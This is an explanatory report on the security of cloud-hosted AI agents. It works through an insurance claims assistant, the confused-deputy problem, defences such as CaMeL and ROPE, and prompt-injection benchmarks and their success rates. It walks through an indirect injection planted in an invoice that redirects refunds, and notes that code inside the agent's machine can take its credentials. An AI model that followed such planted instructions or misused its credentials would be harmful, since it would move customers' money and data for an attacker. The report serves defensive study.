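# Security risks of hosted foundation-model services in cloud computing

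## How a hosted model service works inside a company's cloud

A hosted model service runs foundation models in the cloud for customers, who reach them through an interface and pay by use. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose AI models used in chatbots and coding assistants. Amazon sells access to them through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry, and Google through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google's platform absorbed Vertex AI on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

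A company that only asks a rented model questions takes on fairly modest risks. The risks grow when it connects the model to its own documents, databases and payment systems, and grow again when it lets the model choose what to do with them. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and software carries them out. Microsoft (2026) reported that by November 2026, six months after it launched Agent 365, its system for keeping track of agents, customers had registered more than 50 million agents there, though a registered agent may not be used much.

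A hosted model service runs on ordinary cloud computing, in which the customer specifies work and the provider's machines do it. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, from the think tank Atlantic Council, lists the basic services as processing, storage, logging, and control of identity and access, with the software that loads and serves AI models running on top of them. A mistake in any of these basic services can therefore affect the model and whatever the company has connected to it.

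### One request from start to finish

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant that reads policy documents, looks up customers' claims and can issue refunds. A customer whose kitchen flooded writes through the insurer's website. She says the company charged her deductible twice and asks for the second payment back.

Google has published a similar worked design. *Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud*, by Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford, describes a system that takes a free-text complaint about a broken appliance, checks the warranty and orders a replacement, and shows where each control goes.

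The insurer's software first assembles a prompt containing the insurer's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the model interface, a web address at the cloud provider that accepts and returns text. The model doesn't retain the conversation between calls, so the software includes the conversation so far in every call. If the insurer stopped here, it would have a bare model call, in which a person or an ordinary program decides what to do with the answer.

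The insurer had already chosen its model from a model catalogue, a marketplace or hub that offers third-party models, usually alongside the cloud company's own. Microsoft advertises hundreds of models in Foundry, and Google Cloud offers Anthropic's Claude. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs all of Bedrock's models inside its own infrastructure, regardless of who made them, according to its *Security* page.

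The customer's message passes through a guardrail, a filter that checks text going into or out of a model, before it reaches the model. AWS says Bedrock Guardrails screens for hate speech, violence and "prompt attacks" at thresholds the company sets, and blanks out personal information. Prompt attacks include prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the warranty design, Google's filter, Model Armor, scans the complaint and masks personal details before any agent receives it. Some of these filters are models too. AWS's *Prompt injection security* recommends an optional first step in which a foundation model checks whether the user's input is safe to process.

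The model's training data did not include this customer's policy, so the insurer has loaded its policy documents into a retrieval store, a searchable index of passages. Usually, software has split each document into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. For the question about the double charge, it fetches the clause on deductibles. The store often holds a second copy of the documents, and that copy needs its own access rules.

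AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* distinguishes agents from generative AI whose output people review and use as they see fit. An agent plans and carries out a series of actions by itself, using tool calls. The prompt lists some functions, such as one that fetches a claim by its number and one that refunds a given amount. When the model needs the claim, it writes a structured request with the function's name and the claim number instead of a reply to the customer. The agent's software, which has the access to the claims database that the model lacks, reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. The model then runs again.

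The claim record lists fourteen payments and adjustments. The model writes a few lines of code to add them up, and the agent runs the code in a code interpreter, a managed, isolated machine for running such code. The total confirms the double charge, so the model writes a tool call for the refund.

Because this step moves money, designers like to add checks that do not depend on the model's judgement. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway intercepts tool calls and compares each one with written policies, a feature that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to AWS, once the insurer attaches a policy engine, the Gateway blocks every tool call by default, and each policy allows an exception. The insurer could allow refunds only below a certain sum. The policies cover only traffic through the Gateway, so an agent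 that can reach a tool by another route can bypass them. In December 2026, AWS previewed a related product, Greenlight, which turns plain-language instructions into rules that software checks separately from the model. Its intended uses include refunds, as ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reported.

Kannan and colleagues use simpler checks. A few lines of ordinary code reject any input that isn't a twelve-character serial number before the database query runs, and an employee must click "Approve" before a replacement ships.

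The insurer also keeps a prompt log, a record of the model's inputs and outputs. Amazon calls this feature model invocation logging. Engineers need the log to find out, for example, why the assistant refunded the wrong person. But it also contains whatever customers typed and whatever the tools returned, including names and bank details.

The product names change often. In late 2026 they line up roughly as follows.

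| Part | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface and catalogue | Amazon Bedrock | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Microsoft Foundry |
| Retrieval store | Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base | RAG Engine, Vector Search 2 | Foundry IQ, Azure AI Search |
| Machine that runs the agent | AgentCore Runtime | Agent Runtime | Foundry Agent Service |
| Code interpreter | AgentCore Code Interpreter | The platform's code-execution sandbox | Code Interpreter |
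| Guardrail | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor | Azure AI Content Safety |
| Logs | Model invocation logging, CloudTrail | Cloud Logging, Cloud Audit Logs | Foundry tracing and audit logs |
| Agent's identity | AgentCore Workload Identity | Agent Identity | Entra Agent ID |

The word "gateway" has more than one meaning in this market. It usually means software that holds keys to several model services and routes requests among them. Amazon Bedrock Gateway, new in December 2026, is close to this. Administrators use it to decide which team may run which model and how much each team may spend. AgentCore Gateway and Google's Agent Gateway mainly check the traffic between an agent and tools or other agents.

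### Identities, roles and short-lived credentials

A cloud checks every request for a protected resource in the same way, whether it comes from a person or a program. It looks for a policy that allows the requesting identity to perform the requested action on that resource. A policy is a short document. One example in AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* allows an identity only to read and write files in a single named storage bucket.

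Programs usually get their permissions from a role, an identity that a program takes on while it works and that belongs to no particular person. An agent or its code runs under an execution role. The claims assistant's execution role must allow it to call the model, search the retrieval store, read claims and start refunds. The cloud checks the role, but it doesn't take into account who wrote the message unless the insurer also passes along the customer's identity.

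A role has no password. The program proves that it holds the role by presenting temporary credentials, which are keys that soon expire. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that credentials for agents last 15 to 60 minutes. The program gets the keys for its machine's role by sending a web request to the metadata service, an internal address that provides them to running machines. It signs its requests to storage or databases with these keys and requests new ones when they expire. Developers don't have to write a password into the program, which removes an old and common way of leaking passwords.

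The metadata service gives credentials to the machine, and the insurer's program may not be the only code running there. AWS warns that any code or actor inside the machine can obtain the credentials by calling the service's address. The warning applies to AgentCore's Runtime, Code Interpreter and browser tool whenever the customer gives them an execution role, regardless of network mode. A code interpreter runs code that a model has just written, and that code can do anything the interpreter's role permits.

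AWS therefore advises least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs, and says an execution role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent. Otherwise, an insurance clerk who is only allowed to read claims could obtain a refund by asking the assistant for one. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority can get it to use that authority on their behalf.

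A single agent call involves several identities, and AWS limits each one differently. The agent has its own entry in the company's directory. The execution role sets the broad limits, and a "permission boundary" caps what the role can do even if someone later loosens its policies. The individual call can carry narrower, temporary permissions. A token for the user lets the claims database block one customer from seeing another's file. Conditions can also restrict the region, hours and network from which the permissions work, which makes leaked keys less useful even though they still allow the same actions. The bad practices AWS lists include granting wildcard permissions for convenience and adding permissions whenever an agent hits an error, then never removing them.

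Each AgentCore Gateway has one execution role, so the role behind the insurer's Gateway must cover everything its tools need from AWS, for both lookups and refunds. The insurer must set any narrower limits tool by tool. Google's warranty design instead splits the work among three agents. One reads the complaint and coordinates the other two, only the second can query the database, and only the third can contact the shipping company. Kannan and colleagues say the coordinating agent has no access to personal information, but in their sequence of steps the customer's name and address pass through it on the way to the shipping agent.

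Giving each agent its own identity is a recent practice. Kannan and colleagues prefer Google's Agent Identity to the service accounts that programs traditionally use, because companies give those accounts too many permissions, forget about them and leave reusable keys unsecured. Google ties an agent's tokens to the machine where the agent may run, so a copied token should be useless elsewhere. Google Cloud also has service agents, identities that Google creates and manages so that a service can act in a customer's project. Microsoft says that every agent on Foundry gets an Entra Agent ID, but that agents still in development within one project share an identity. AWS did not begin previewing a way to tell apart agents that run under the same role until late 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*.

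### Private networks and outbound rules

In addition to permissions, which limit what an identity may do, network rules control which machines can exchange traffic at all. The insurer can place the assistant in a private network, a section of the cloud that the public internet cannot reach directly, and add outbound rules that list the outside addresses its machines may contact. In the warranty design, a perimeter keeps the database's contents from being sent to the internet, and a proxy lets the shipping agent reach only approved vendors. Foundry can similarly run agents inside the customer's own virtual network, which Microsoft presents as a control on data leaving the company.

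Security controls vary by product. Google Cloud's table of controls shows that its agent platform as a whole supports all four: data residency, customer-managed encryption keys, a network perimeter, and logs of access by Google staff. The table shows support for two of these in Vector Search 2 and one in RAG Engine, both of which hold company documents.

### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers publish a shared responsibility model that divides security duties between them and their customers. The split depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents plain machines looks after the operating system, while one that rents a finished application looks after little more than its users, data and settings. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the customer is always responsible for its data, its identities, the devices its staff use and its configuration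 choices.

Even for a bare model call, the insurer has to deal with the hardest new problem, prompt injection. AWS takes responsibility for the data centres, the network and the Bedrock service, but leaves preventing prompt injection to the customer. It compares the problem to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program runs them. In that case, AWS supplies a sound database and the customer has to write code that uses it safely. The comparison makes clear who is responsible, but it is less helpful about how to prevent prompt injection, because prompts, unlike databases, offer no dependable way to mark input as mere data.

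Microsoft divides security responsibilities similarly. It secures the hosting of the model and supplies content filters that vary with the service tier. The customer decides what data the system may use, who may use it and how long to keep its output, and has to address prompt injection through input checks, access controls and monitoring. In its equivalent list, Google Cloud asks customers to manage access, secure and test their own applications, keep their software images up to date, and watch for and report incidents. The list does not mention prompt injection.

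AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* opens with the same division between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud that AWS applies to Bedrock, but an agent gives the customer more to do. The insurer now has to set the execution role's permissions, decide which tools the assistant may call and with what arguments, decide whether the code interpreter gets a role, write the outbound rules, and choose which actions need a person's approval. If a refund goes wrong because of one of those settings, the insurer also has to investigate, because AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* limits AWS's role to incidents in the service itself.

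The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, would spread responsibility more widely. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) calls for exactly one accountable party per component and gives the example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation that contains the damage, and the application's developer for guardrails and data access. The company that deploys the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and responding to the incident. For agents, CoSAI gives the platform provider primary responsibility for safety controls around tool calls and the developer a supporting role. This is more responsibility than the providers accept on their own pages, and the framework is not binding. An insurer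 that builds its own assistant is both developer and deployer, so it would still have two of the four roles. Researchers and providers have also disagreed about who is responsible for particular flaws.

### Where the exposures sit

A diagram of the claims assistant has the agent in the middle, the model above it, and the retrieval store and prompt log below. The customer's message enters from the left through the guardrail. Tool calls go out on the right to the claims database, the payment system and the code interpreter. A line around the whole diagram marks the private network.

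The inputs to the prompt include the customer's message, passages from the retrieval store, and results from every tool. The passages and results also arrive as text, and an outsider may have written some of that text, such as a plumber's invoice in the claim file. Prompt injection through retrieved passages or tool results is called indirect prompt injection.

The execution role sets the permissions for the connections shown by the arrows on the right, and so limits how much a misled agent could do. A separate rule controls access to the model, and someone with stolen credentials for it could run up the insurer's bill without accessing the claims database.

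The stored data is in the two boxes at the bottom, along with any conversations the agent saves. Anyone who can read the prompt log can read what customers wrote, even without permission to open any claims.

The box at the top of the diagram is the third-party model. If the cloud provider runs it, the insurer depends on the provider's isolation and on how the maker trained the model. If the insurer instead deploys a model from the catalogue on machines it rents, the model's files and any code packaged with them run inside the line around the diagram.

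## Why access rules and network rules miss instructions inside text

Suppose the plumber's invoice in the kitchen claim contains an instruction for the assistant to refund a charge on someone else's claim. If the model follows it, the agent sends the payment system a refund request under its execution role. The cloud's policy engine checks only identity, action and resource, and the role is allowed to issue refunds on claims, so the request passes. A legitimate refund request would pass for the same reason, and neither request records whose words prompted it.

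Network rules use even less information than access rules. They check the traffic's destination and port (the number that identifies which service on a machine the traffic is for) against a list the insurer has written. That list has to include the payment system for the assistant to do its job. An outbound rule will stop the assistant from sending claim files to an unknown server, but not from sending them through the insurer's own email service if the assistant uses that service to write to customers.

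Policies on tool calls go further because they also check arguments. A $500 limit on refunds blocks any single fraudulent refund above that amount, but it allows one for $400 regardless of who wanted it.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in its own system directory, so that it could record statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

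The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the system directory. The compiler could not specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing one. That fixed the compiler, but some applications needed more than two sources of authority, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

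Like the compiler, the claims assistant holds a powerful role and takes requests from people who don't, but its problem is harder to fix. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the user's output and which wrote the company's statistics, so they could choose the permissions for each. The assistant's prompt combines the insurer's instructions, the customer's message and the plumber's invoice. The model produces a tool call from all of it at once, so no line of code marks where the invoice starts to influence the call.

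David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

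### What a user can reach through an agent

Let P(x) be the set of things that identity x may do, each one an action on a resource. If the tools check only the agent's role, then anyone who can steer the agent can reach, at worst, everything in

P(role).

If the tools also check the user's own permissions, the reach shrinks to

P(role) ∩ P(user),

the actions that both the role and the user may perform. Strictly, the agent also needs a tool that can carry out the action, though a code interpreter with a role attached will do for most of them. AWS gives much the same advice without the notation. *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* tells customers to assume that an agent can use any permission they grant it, and to ask how much harm would follow if it acted outside its intended use.

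For the owner of the flooded kitchen, a few of the permissions might look like this.

| Action | Role | Customer | Role ∩ customer | Plumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read another customer's claim | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refund a duplicate charge on her claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund a charge on another claim | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change her postal address | No | Yes | No | No |

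If the tools check only the role, she can reach four of the five actions, two of them on other people's claims. If they enforce the intersection, she can reach two, both on her own claim. She can still change her address on the website, but not through the assistant. Customers can't normally pay themselves, so for the third row the insurer has to create a narrow permission that lets a customer trigger the refund of a confirmed duplicate charge. Without it, the intersection would contain no refunds, and the assistant couldn't help her.

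The plumber never logs in, so a tool that checks the current user's permissions checks the customer's, and a sentence in the invoice could still trigger either of the two actions the customer is allowed to take. David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. In the notation above, the agent keeps only P(role) ∩ P(user) ∩ P(author), for every author whose text is in the prompt. The plumber may do none of the five things in the table, so once the model has read the invoice, the assistant can't do any of them for the customer either, unless the insurer has some other component read invoices.

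This kind of reasoning shows which attacks a design permits, but not how often they succeed. The table would be the same whether an attacker needed one attempt or a thousand to get the model to follow the instructions in the invoice. Only experiments on particular models can measure the success rate. The "No" entries are more informative, because where the tools enforce a "No", the success rate is zero whatever the model outputs.

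### Why models confuse data with instructions

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text that the model retrieves. Early writing on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. Those products have changed since, but the claims assistant still puts retrieved text and instructions into one prompt.

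David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison AWS makes. Programmers stopped SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program fixes the command first and supplies the user's text separately, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, but a language model handles everything as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one.

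Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to grammar. A parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL's grammar distinguishes them, but no grammar of English marks "send the payment to the account below" as an order when the customer writes it and as content when the plumber does. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and models tend to do so wherever the instructions appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably made models separate instructions from data.

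To reduce the risk, model makers train models to give priority to some parts of the prompt, developers mark outside text as data, and guardrails look for attacks. David C accepts that such measures make injection harder, but warns customers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Measured attack success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker's persistence. For an insurer deciding what the assistant may do, David C's more useful advice is to put the main safeguards in ordinary software outside the model, where text in an invoice cannot change them.

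### Narrowing the role for each request

One such safeguard is for the tools to enforce the intersection using the customer's token. The insurer's login system signs and issues the token when she logs in, and the agent's software attaches it to each tool call. The token is sent outside the prompt and the model doesn't write it, so nothing in the invoice can change it into another customer's token.

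Tools that sit on AWS services need permissions in AWS's own terms. AWS's guidance deals with agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and says that customers who run their own MCP server can make it translate a user's token into a suitable role. They can also narrow a role for a single operation with a session policy. The execution role in AgentCore applies in full to everything the agent does, and the runtime's settings offer no way to reduce it for one invocation. The agent's code has to do that. Before calling a tool, it asks AWS's Security Token Service for temporary credentials for a role and attaches a session policy to the request. The credentials then permit only what the role and the session policy both allow:

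P(role) ∩ P(session policy).

A session policy can remove permissions but never add any. If the insurer uses AWS's ready-made read-only policy as the session policy for a role that can also write and delete, the resulting credentials can only read. For a claim lookup, the insurer could write a narrower policy that covers one customer's records.

The invoice cannot influence that customer's number if ordinary code copies it from the login token. But if the model supplies the number, an injected sentence can change it, and the session policy will then allow access to the wrong customer's records. The execution role also needs permission to request the other role, so code that obtains the execution role's keys could make the same request without the session policy. AWS advises using the execution role itself only for baseline needs such as writing logs. This doesn't prevent such a request, but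 it does stop the role from accessing customer data directly.

AWS's managed MCP servers also now add a label to every request they pass on to other AWS services, and callers can't forge it. A company can write a policy that forbids deletions whenever the label is present, even under a role that lets human staff delete things. The label shows that a request came through a server built for agents, but not whether the customer or the plumber was behind it. Requests that an agent makes through a command line don't get the label.

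### Separating the plan from the text

Identity checks and session policies don't stop an attack that stays within the customer's own permissions. Suppose the refund tool takes the destination account as an argument, and the model follows an instruction in the invoice to use the plumber's account. The customer is allowed to trigger this refund and the session policy permits it, so the refund goes to the plumber.

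CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that decides what to do. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a complete program before anything else happens. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a step requires reading an invoice, for example, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second, quarantined model, which can return a value but can't change the plan.

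For the double charge, the program might fetch the claim, list the payments, look for a duplicate, and refund it if there is one. An instruction in the invoice to send an email has no effect, because the program has no such step. Foerster and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. It doesn't protect the program's values, since the quarantined model may still return a false amount or account number taken from the invoice. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and the interpreter checks the tags before each tool call. If the insurer required the destination account to come from the customer's record, the interpreter would refuse a refund to the plumber's account number, because that number would be tagged as coming from the invoice.

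FIDES, by Costa and colleagues (2025), does something similar one step at a time. It calls the planner again after each action but hides the tools' output from it, and it labels data for integrity and confidentiality. Both designs belong to an older line of work on information flow. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk had already formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted results.

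Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks for agents with tools, CaMeL completed 77% against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Later measurements found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with newer, mostly small models on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Injected instructions succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed without an attack, first undefended and then with CaMeL.

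| Model | All three groups | Banking | Workplace chat | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% → 52.6% | 62.5% → 43.8% | 95.2% → 42.9% | 70.0% → 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 40.4% | 56.3% → 43.8% | 95.2% → 23.8% | 55.0% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% → 38.6% | 93.8% → 37.5% | 95.2% → 19.0% | 80.0% → 60.0% |

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the large differences depend heavily on the kind of task. Two of the three models lost no completed tasks in travel booking, while all three lost more than half in workplace chat.

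CaMeL performs worst when the agent must read something before it can know what to do. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require the agent to change its plan and follow a helpful third-party instruction, such as a request to log in before paying. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defense.

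The zero overstates CaMeL's weakness, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks with the property that CaMeL can't handle and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. CaMeL would normally ask before taking an action that depends on untrusted text. But a customer who has to approve every unexpected step will soon click "yes" without reading. The insurer's own work is probably a mix of predictable tasks, such as refunding a duplicate charge, and tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as doing whatever the adjuster's letter asks.

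More flexible designs did somewhat better on the same tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules that a model writes and updates, completed 7% with GPT-4o and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but lets a model approve departures from it, completed 30% and 37%. CaMeL's difficulty is common among defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 of them and found that most can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads, and that 33 require extra computation.

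### Successors in 2026

Foerster and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, extended it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to do this. Their planner instead writes a program with branches for likely situations, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs contain about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the program, but a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement can make the agent follow an existing branch and end up on the attacker's site.

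Other designs drop the fixed plan and check each call when it is made. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have a model read the user's request, and no outside text, to decide where each sensitive value may come from. The permitted sources are the request itself, an authenticated sender the user named, or protected records such as the user's past transactions. Ordinary software then blocks any sensitive call whose value doesn't appear in a permitted source. The plumber's account number appears only in the invoice, so the software would block the refund regardless of how the invoice is worded.

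On the AgentDyn tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence, and ROPE let through 0.3% of attacks. Three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn. *AutoDojo*, from much the same group, reports 43.3% of tasks completed and 2.1% of attacks let through for the same combination under the benchmark's standard attack, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Ma and colleagues also prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach a parameter protected by such a source rule. The proof assumes that authentication works, that the tools are honest and that the insurer has marked the right parameters as sensitive.

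*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks what each call would do, just before it runs, against authority derived from the user's authenticated request. On eight benchmarks, the system completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent, which would be a much smaller loss than CaMeL's. However, the proofs apply to a stricter configuration than the one tested. The tested configuration can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked, and such a call may lack the separation from untrusted text that the proof requires.

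All of these designs control actions, so they don't stop an invoice from leading the assistant to give the customer a false summary of her claim, which requires no tool call. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves that problem aside. It also demonstrates two ways information could leak from CaMeL indirectly, for instance through whether a step fails. Every design trusts the user's own message, so if a customer pastes in text from a scam website, that text has the same authority as her own instructions.

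The insurer would also have to write the rules. *AutoDojo* describes CaMeL and ROPE as immune to rewordings of an attack only when their policies are correct, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES are relative to specifications set in advance. "Refunds go only to the account on record" is an easy rule to write, but someone has to write its equivalent for every argument of every tool, or let a model infer the rules from the customer's request. A request to refund the second deductible is specific enough for that, but many customers will just write "please sort out my claim".

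## Controlled tests of prompt injection

Researchers measure how often a model follows instructions like the one in the plumber's invoice by testing it in simulations of systems like the claims assistant, without moving real money.

A typical test gives the agent an ordinary task, such as refunding a duplicate charge, along with simulated tools and records. Researchers hide an instruction with a different goal, such as paying another account, in something the agent will read. After the run, software checks the simulated bank for the payment to the other account, which means the attack succeeded, and for the customer's refund, which means the agent completed its task. Both can happen in the same run. The researchers repeat the test with many combinations of tasks and hostile goals, and also run the tasks without hostile text for comparison.

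AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a model for later tests of prompt injection. It simulates an office, a workplace chat, a bank and a travel agency, and combines ordinary tasks in these settings with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Attacks on the best agents that year succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases, and those agents completed fewer than two-thirds of the ordinary tasks.

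Fixed sets of attacks become less useful as tests when models learn to resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts against two small models trained this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models do too well for the results to be informative.

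Researchers count completed tasks as well as successful attacks because an agent that does nothing resists every attack but also completes none of its users' tasks. The security company Reco ran attacks against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and gave them nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, while Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time and usually explained what was wrong.

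### Competitions and the number of attacks

A fixed test contains only known attacks. To find new ones, the testing company Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack models whose names it hides. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 such challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes. Zou and colleagues analysed a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million injection attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded.

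Gray Swan's newest challenge ran for twelve days in November 2026. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants broke a model, and they averaged more than 130 successes each, so the attacker's skill matters a great deal. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% per attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The competitions also collect jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own safety rules, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone.

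A test can produce many successful attacks but cover only a few kinds. PIPETTE ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both versions. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version failed in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were known weak spots, but the version trained on the larger collection also did worse in two of the other three set-ups. According to Help Net Security, the researchers' explanation is that a tool that finds one trick keeps rewording it. An insurer whose supplier advertises testing against thousands of attacks should ask how many kinds of attack the tests included.

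### What the published rates count

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's main figures come from GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models automatically, and give the share of individual attempts that fail. For indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, against 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, a model of the same generation as Astra. Attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeed about 14 times as often as on Astra, so an insurer's security team learns very little from the statement "we use GPT-6".

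Gray Swan also tested Astra for OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. Its figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario, averaged over scenarios. Gray Swan's public tracker also uses 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst results, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot.

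| Model | Test of indirect injection | What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, automated attacker | Single attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, automated attacker | Single attempts | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, automated attacker | Single attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan for OpenAI | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan for OpenAI | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
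| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | 94.3% |

Astra is 18 times as hard to attack as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test, but a little over three times as hard in Gray Swan's. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the test partly measures resistance to an attacker that Astra was trained against. Gray Swan's figure is the better guide for customers because its attacks came from people outside OpenAI. However, those people wrote the attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so they could not have designed them for Astra.

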